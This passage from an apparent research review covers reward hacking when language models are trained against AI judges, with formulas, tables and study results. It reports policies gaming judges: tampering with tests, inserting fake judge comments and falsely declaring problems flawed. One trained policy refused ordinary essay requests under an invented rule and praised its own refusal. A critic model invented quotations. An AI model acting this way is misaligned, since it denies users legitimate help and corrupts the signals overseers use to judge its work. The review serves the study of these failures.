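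The planted strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than anyone would expect in ordinary data. The two-pattern runs are more realistic. Lyu and colleagues compare them with *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which a model can pass a number puzzle by tampering with the test. In that study, cheating in about 1% of the training examples was enough for the cheating to return during reinforcement learning.

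The level of 1.92 almost certainly doesn't carry over to other training settings. In another of Prime Intellect's experiments, the secret word was "Tuesday", and only 0.16% of the model's stories contained it at first. With 128 stories per step, that is about 0.2 rewards per step, a tenth of the level in the Columbia runs. Yet after 100 steps, 47.7% of the stories contained it. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in the Columbia runs, which probably explains much of the difference. Deng and colleagues also found that the same starting policy began cheating at very different times when they changed the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of attempts per task. Exposure is therefore more useful for ranking flaws within one planned run than for deciding whether a run is safe.

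Rare patterns are also hard to measure. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 answers, its exposure in the Columbia setting is probably below 0.19, but it could still matter in a longer or more aggressive run. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate the frequency of rare coding exploits by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards them. Early in training, its estimates were too low by a factor of up to 100,000. One reason was that most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce a cheat. The trend in the estimates still predicted which exploits would become common, but EleutherAI used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning and considers its test unrealistically easy.

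Finally, all 14 patterns replace the answer, whereas headings or self-praise can accompany a good one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared the odds of a feature appearing in good and poor answers early in training. When the odds were about equal, exploitation began between steps 68 and 116. When the odds in good answers were only a little over half those in poor ones, it began at steps 460 and 478. The comparison is based on six runs, but it makes sense that a feature spreads faster when it appears in answers that training already reinforces. To predict this kind of exploitation, a designer would have to consider the rest of the answer as well as the feature.

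### Auditing a judge with and without the policy

Testing the judge alone can sometimes be enough. The small xVerify judge accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems. Even a policy that wrote only these strings would earn just about one reward per step (256 × 0.004), and no policy exploited this judge. But the test covers only the strings in it. Lyu and colleagues found that one string's false-positive rate could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings, so a judge that rejects "[" might still accept "{".

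When a judge accepts some strings, a designer also needs to know how often the policy writes them. Measuring this takes little compute, since 4,000 answers are only about 5% of those in one training run, but it requires some way to tell that an accepted answer is wrong. That is easy for "{", but not for the plausible wrong solutions that Wang's judges accepted.

The judge's verdicts alone can't show whether any of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical cases that have the same judge and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The judge gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same records, and no program that relies only on those records can tell the cases apart. Correct labels for even some of the accepted answers can help. Moya and colleagues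 used such labels to reduce the number of wrong answers accepted while increasing the number of correct answers.

With labels, a designer can estimate p × F without a list of suspicious strings, by measuring the share of sampled answers that show a pattern and are wrong but that the judge approves. The designer still has to recognise which of those answers share a pattern. A repeated "{" is easy to spot, but a hundred wrong solutions might share a much less obvious habit, such as skipping the last step of a calculation.

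## How fast and how far exploitation goes as training continues

Even when exposure correctly predicts the first exploit, it doesn't show how much harm the rest of training will do.

By 2022, there was evidence that optimising a flawed reward more strongly could reduce true success, sometimes abruptly. Pan and colleagues trained agents on nine flawed hand-written rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the size of the policy network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. With five of the rewards, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks alone would have given no warning. In one such case, the larger networks learned to stop their car on the motorway ramp.

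Greater capability didn't always make results worse. When Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane in the Atari game for surviving without shooting much, larger networks flew better and also scored more points, the true goal. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study of models that take images and text, found that larger models exploited flawed rewards less, although it still recorded some exploitation at 32 billion parameters. A more capable agent can find more exploits, but it can also do more of the real task, and either effect might be larger.

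### Why true reward can rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of optimization pressure more precisely. Because human grades are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized policies against those.

The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward R follows

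R = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n samples, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly exploitation reduces it. The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. For reinforcement learning, the true reward peaks where the derivative, α − β ln d − β, equals zero, which happens at d = e^(α/β − 1). The true reward at that point is βd.

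If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is about 20 nats, and beyond 148 nats the policy is worse than when it started. Lowering β to 0.35 raises the peak to 2.24 and moves it to about 41 nats. In the reinforcement learning experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while β fell as the reward model grew. Larger reward models therefore gave a higher and later peak.

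The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This doesn't fit easily with Pan and colleagues' results, but the comparison covers only two sizes.

The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar answers. For example, longer answers might usually be better in the reward model's training data, and the model might keep giving higher scores to longer answers past the point where length helps. Random errors alone wouldn't cause the fall. If the score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, answers that scored one point higher would be half a point better on average, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall.

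*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fits about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

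σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true rewards. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain, and more pressure risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The logarithm grows slowly. With p equal to 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%.

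In their experiments, the best true reward closely followed the predicted pattern over that range. But they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so the formula still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers, instead of rising and then falling. For instance, a judge that adds two points to every answer's true score is inaccurate but ranks the answers perfectly, so choosing the answer it scores highest does no harm.

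### More approval without more correct answers

Training against Gao and colleagues' reward models helped for a while before exploitation outweighed the benefit. In October 2026, Wang found almost no such helpful period when the judges had no reference answers.

Wang trained two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic problems. Eight models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, served as judges. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four runs of each. Most runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step and no penalty for KL divergence.

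Wang tested accuracy on 200 problems that the policies had not trained on. No combination's average accuracy rose by more than four percentage points at any test during training, about the size of the sampling error. The judges' acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. The table shows three of these combinations and the control run that rewarded correct answers.

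| Policy | Source of reward | Answers accepted, start | Answers accepted, step 150 | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 78% | 61% | 61% |
| 1.5B | correct answers | – | – | 61% | 65% |

Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary student mistakes. The 7-billion-parameter judge, the strongest in the study, accepted the solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. In a sample of 220 accepted answers marked as wrong, 127 had an incorrect plan for the calculation, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 were based on a misreading of the problem. Wang saw no tricks like a lone "{". In most combinations, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

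Accuracy during training could have misled a designer, because it rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. The policy sampled words according to their probabilities in training, but always chose the most probable word on the test. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it sampled words but by only 3.5 points when it chose the most probable ones, and the smaller gain could be noise. The policy was mostly giving its most likely answers more consistently. This also happened early in the control runs, so it isn't a sign of exploitation.

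Exploitation began quickly with the weaker judges, often within 20 steps. Moya and colleagues show mathematically how it can speed itself up. They assume a judge that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and track the ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones. The logarithm of this ratio grows at the rate

p(1 − p)(L + qB).

Here p is the share of all answers that the judge accepts, and q is the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. B measures how differently training has to change the policy to favour each kind of answer, and is never negative. L measures whether learning to give correct answers also makes accepted wrong answers more or less likely, so it can have either sign. As q grows, accepted wrong answers contribute more to each update, which pushes the policy further towards them. The factor p(1 − p) slows the change once the judge accepts nearly everything.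 The formula shows how exploitation can accelerate, but it can't be used to predict when this will happen, because it describes an idealised form of training and B and L can change during training.

### The judge's quality or its lead over the policy

One account is that how fast exploitation grows depends on the gap between the judge's ability and the policy's, so the judge should become easier to fool as the policy catches up with it and overtakes it. The other is that the judge's own quality matters most, whichever policy trains on it.

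To compare them, Wang measured how much more often a judge accepted wrong answers than it had at the start:

h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the false-positive rate before training and F is the current one. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. If the rate rises from 27% to 86%, h is about 0.81.

Wang then chose two pairs of combinations in which the judge with the larger lead over its policy was also the worse judge. The AUROC column shows how well each judge separated correct answers from wrong ones before training. Each pair has two rows, with the larger lead first.

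| Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's size ÷ policy's size | AUROC | Step when h reached 0.3 | Average h, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 6.3 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 4.9 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 3.1 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 2.0 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |

In each pair, the policies exploited the first combination sooner and more thoroughly than the second. If the gap determined how quickly policies exploit a judge, the first should have taken at least as long to exploit as the second. This result is good evidence against a simple version of the gap explanation, at least for judges as large as the policy or larger.

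The evidence is less clear across all 12 combinations. The correlation between a judge's AUROC and the later level of h was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so better judges were exploited less. The correlation with the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang couldn't establish that they differed. Neither correlation with the speed of exploitation was clearly different from zero.

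The way Wang calculated the gap makes it hard to separate from the judge's quality. With logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the gap is

logit(judge's AUROC) − logit(policy's accuracy).

For the first combination in the table, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. The second term depends only on the policy, so among combinations that share a policy, ranking by the gap gives the same order as ranking by AUROC. There were only two policies, so adding more policies would help much more than adding more judges.

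Wang also tried a judge with 0.6 billion parameters, smaller than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy exploited it about as fast as it exploited the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. But the smaller judge came from a newer model family and solved 58.5% of the test problems itself, close to the policy's 61%, so the experiment didn't test a much weaker judge.

A judge's size doesn't reliably predict its quality across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with an h of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). Within each family, though, the larger judge was harder to exploit.

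*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that increasing the judge's size can still help once the judge is larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy did best with a 14-billion-parameter judge, the largest tested with it. The study measured the quality of the resulting policies, so it supports using a larger judge but doesn't show what determines how fast policies exploit the judge.

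The policy's own accuracy limits how far the judge's approval can exceed the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy as

(1 − a)F − aM ≤ 1 − a,

where a is the accuracy, F is the false-positive rate and M is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. In Zhou's main experiment, a model trained on its own judgements without writing out its reasoning. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The difference was about 74 points, close to the limit of 79. When the model could reason in writing, its accuracy was already 84%, which left a limit of 16 points, and the difference reached only 9. A weak policy therefore has more room to inflate its score, even though the gap account treats it as the easier one to supervise.

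### Adding a critic to help a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) favour the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

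The judged reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, exploitation came faster. Both accounts predict this, because weakening the judge while keeping the same policy lowers the judge's quality and widens the policy's lead over it. Wang's pairs are a better test of which of the two matters, but the policies there were much smaller and never clearly outperformed their judges. That lead could still matter in the case that most worries Kenton and colleagues, where the policy can do things the judge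 cannot check.

The proposed remedy is debate training. One copy of the policy, the generator, writes a solution, and another, the critic, argues against it. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. If a share r of the votes favours the solution, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. Training improves both roles, so the critic that helps the judge becomes more capable along with the generator.

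| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as reward | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak as training continued. On tasks without known answers, this stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a designer can't see when accuracy is about to fall and so can't tell when to stop training.

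Part of the advantage may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the judge-only runs, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so the generator had been trained less after the same number of steps. This could delay exploitation without any help from the critic, though it is less obvious why it would raise the peak. A judge-only run at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

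The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate. Penalties for exceeding a limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and improved accuracy, even though the replies were often full of capital letters and accusations.

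The generator exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one. Adding a critic that didn't train alongside the generator gave no improvement over the judge alone. All the experiments used mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake. It may be much harder to expose a persuasive but poor answer to a question about policy or ethics.

Zhou tested a simpler remedy by making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the policy's. This lowered the false-positive rate on wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%, and the rate stayed at zero when Zhou used the method as the reward in training. Telling the judge to recompute the answer had not helped, perhaps because the proposed solution influenced its calculation. The remedy requires a judge that can solve most of the problems itself, so it offers little protection once the policy surpasses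 the judge's ability.

### Judges that reason before they score

Written reasoning could also make a judge harder to fool, but it may only hide the exploitation. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning on general requests such as writing an essay. (They are a different team from the one that studied the robot and the faucet.)

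The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were trained to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. Each judge then provided the reward for training three different policies, and the reference judge scored the results.

Policies trained on judges without reasoning eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge criteria written by the reference judge didn't prevent it either.

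Policies trained on reasoning judges appeared to do much better. Their scores from the reference judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. One user asked for a 350-word essay about which habits to change to succeed. The policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, marked its response as finished and added a note praising the refusal. It used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected.

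The reference judge gave these refusals high scores, and changing its prompt to warn against them didn't solve the problem. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades the public benchmark Arena-Hard by comparing answers with those of another model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A similar policy, trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. This policy did answer the prompts, but it surrounded its answers with repeated self-praise and invented requirements that the answers met.

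The high scores were therefore not evidence of quality. The reasoning judges may have passed on the reference judge's weaknesses, because they had learned to imitate its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies again scored well with the training judge and poorly with the reference judge. But GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, so different models share at least some of the weaknesses.

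A judge's agreement with the reference judge predicted training outcomes poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9. Yet only policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge got low scores from the reference judge. Training with either judge ended in exploitation.

These results make it harder to rely on a stronger model as the measure of true success. If a policy finds a flaw that the training judge and the stronger model share, both models' scores rise together, which looks like real improvement. Zhou found that wrong answers optimized against a 4-billion-parameter judge became more convincing to judges from other families and to one with 14 billion parameters. Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. A designer needs to check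 at least some answers another way, even if only by reading them.

### When steps, samples and KL divergence mislead

Training steps are hard to compare across studies. Wang used 64 answers per step, while Lyu and colleagues used 256 and a learning rate one-third as large. Liu and colleagues used at least 1,024, so their policies had trained on at least 700,000 answers before they suddenly improved with the reference judge. A 150-step run in Wang's study used 9,600. Short runs without exploitation, like those in DeepMind's study of image-based rewards, don't rule out a change much later in training.

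The number of training steps before exploitation starts also depends on how the start is defined. With Wang's smaller policy and the Qwen 7B judge, h reached 0.3 after about 49 steps but would have needed roughly 192 to reach 0.5, because it levelled off at around 0.37. Deng and colleagues define the start as the first step at which at least half of all sampled outputs show exploitation, which could come much later in a policy that still gets many answers right.

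When a designer picks the best of n samples, the number of samples overstates the pressure. The KL divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

so 1,000 samples give about 5.9 nats and 60,000 give only about 10. Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to results with up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted what would happen up to 60,000.

Sampling can also miss exploits that reinforcement learning would find. If a policy writes a certain trick once in a million answers, 8,192 samples have less than a 1% chance of including it. Reinforcement learning can first reward something similar but more common, and the resulting change in the policy may make the trick more likely. A safe result with many samples is therefore weak evidence that a long training run will also be safe.

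Measuring training by KL divergence instead of steps partly accounts for differences in learning rate and batch size. In Wang's first pair, exploitation came 2.6 times sooner measured in steps and 2.3 times sooner measured in KL divergence, so both measures led to the same conclusion. But the divergence an exploit requires depends on how common the exploit was before training. A policy that already writes a winning phrase fairly often can become badly exploitative while its KL divergence from its starting point is still small.

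The units of KL divergence can also mislead. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the reported KL divergence rose from 0.0009 to only 0.0073. If these figures were totals for whole answers, such a large drop would be very surprising. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of K can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(K/2), which is about 2 points from the starting policy at step 15 and 6 points at step 45. The two accuracies could therefore differ by at most about 8 points. Chance may account for some of the drop, since the test had only 84 questions, but the reported figures could also be averages per token. Over a 200-token answer, 0.0073 per token adds up to about 1.5 nats, which is easily enough to allow the drop. Wang reports totals for whole answers, so comparing the two studies' figures directly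 would make the legal model look almost unchanged.

Many training methods penalise KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't stop policies from exploiting non-reasoning judges. A penalty can hold the policy near its best point only if the designer knows roughly where that point is, and the designer can't find it from the judge's own scores.
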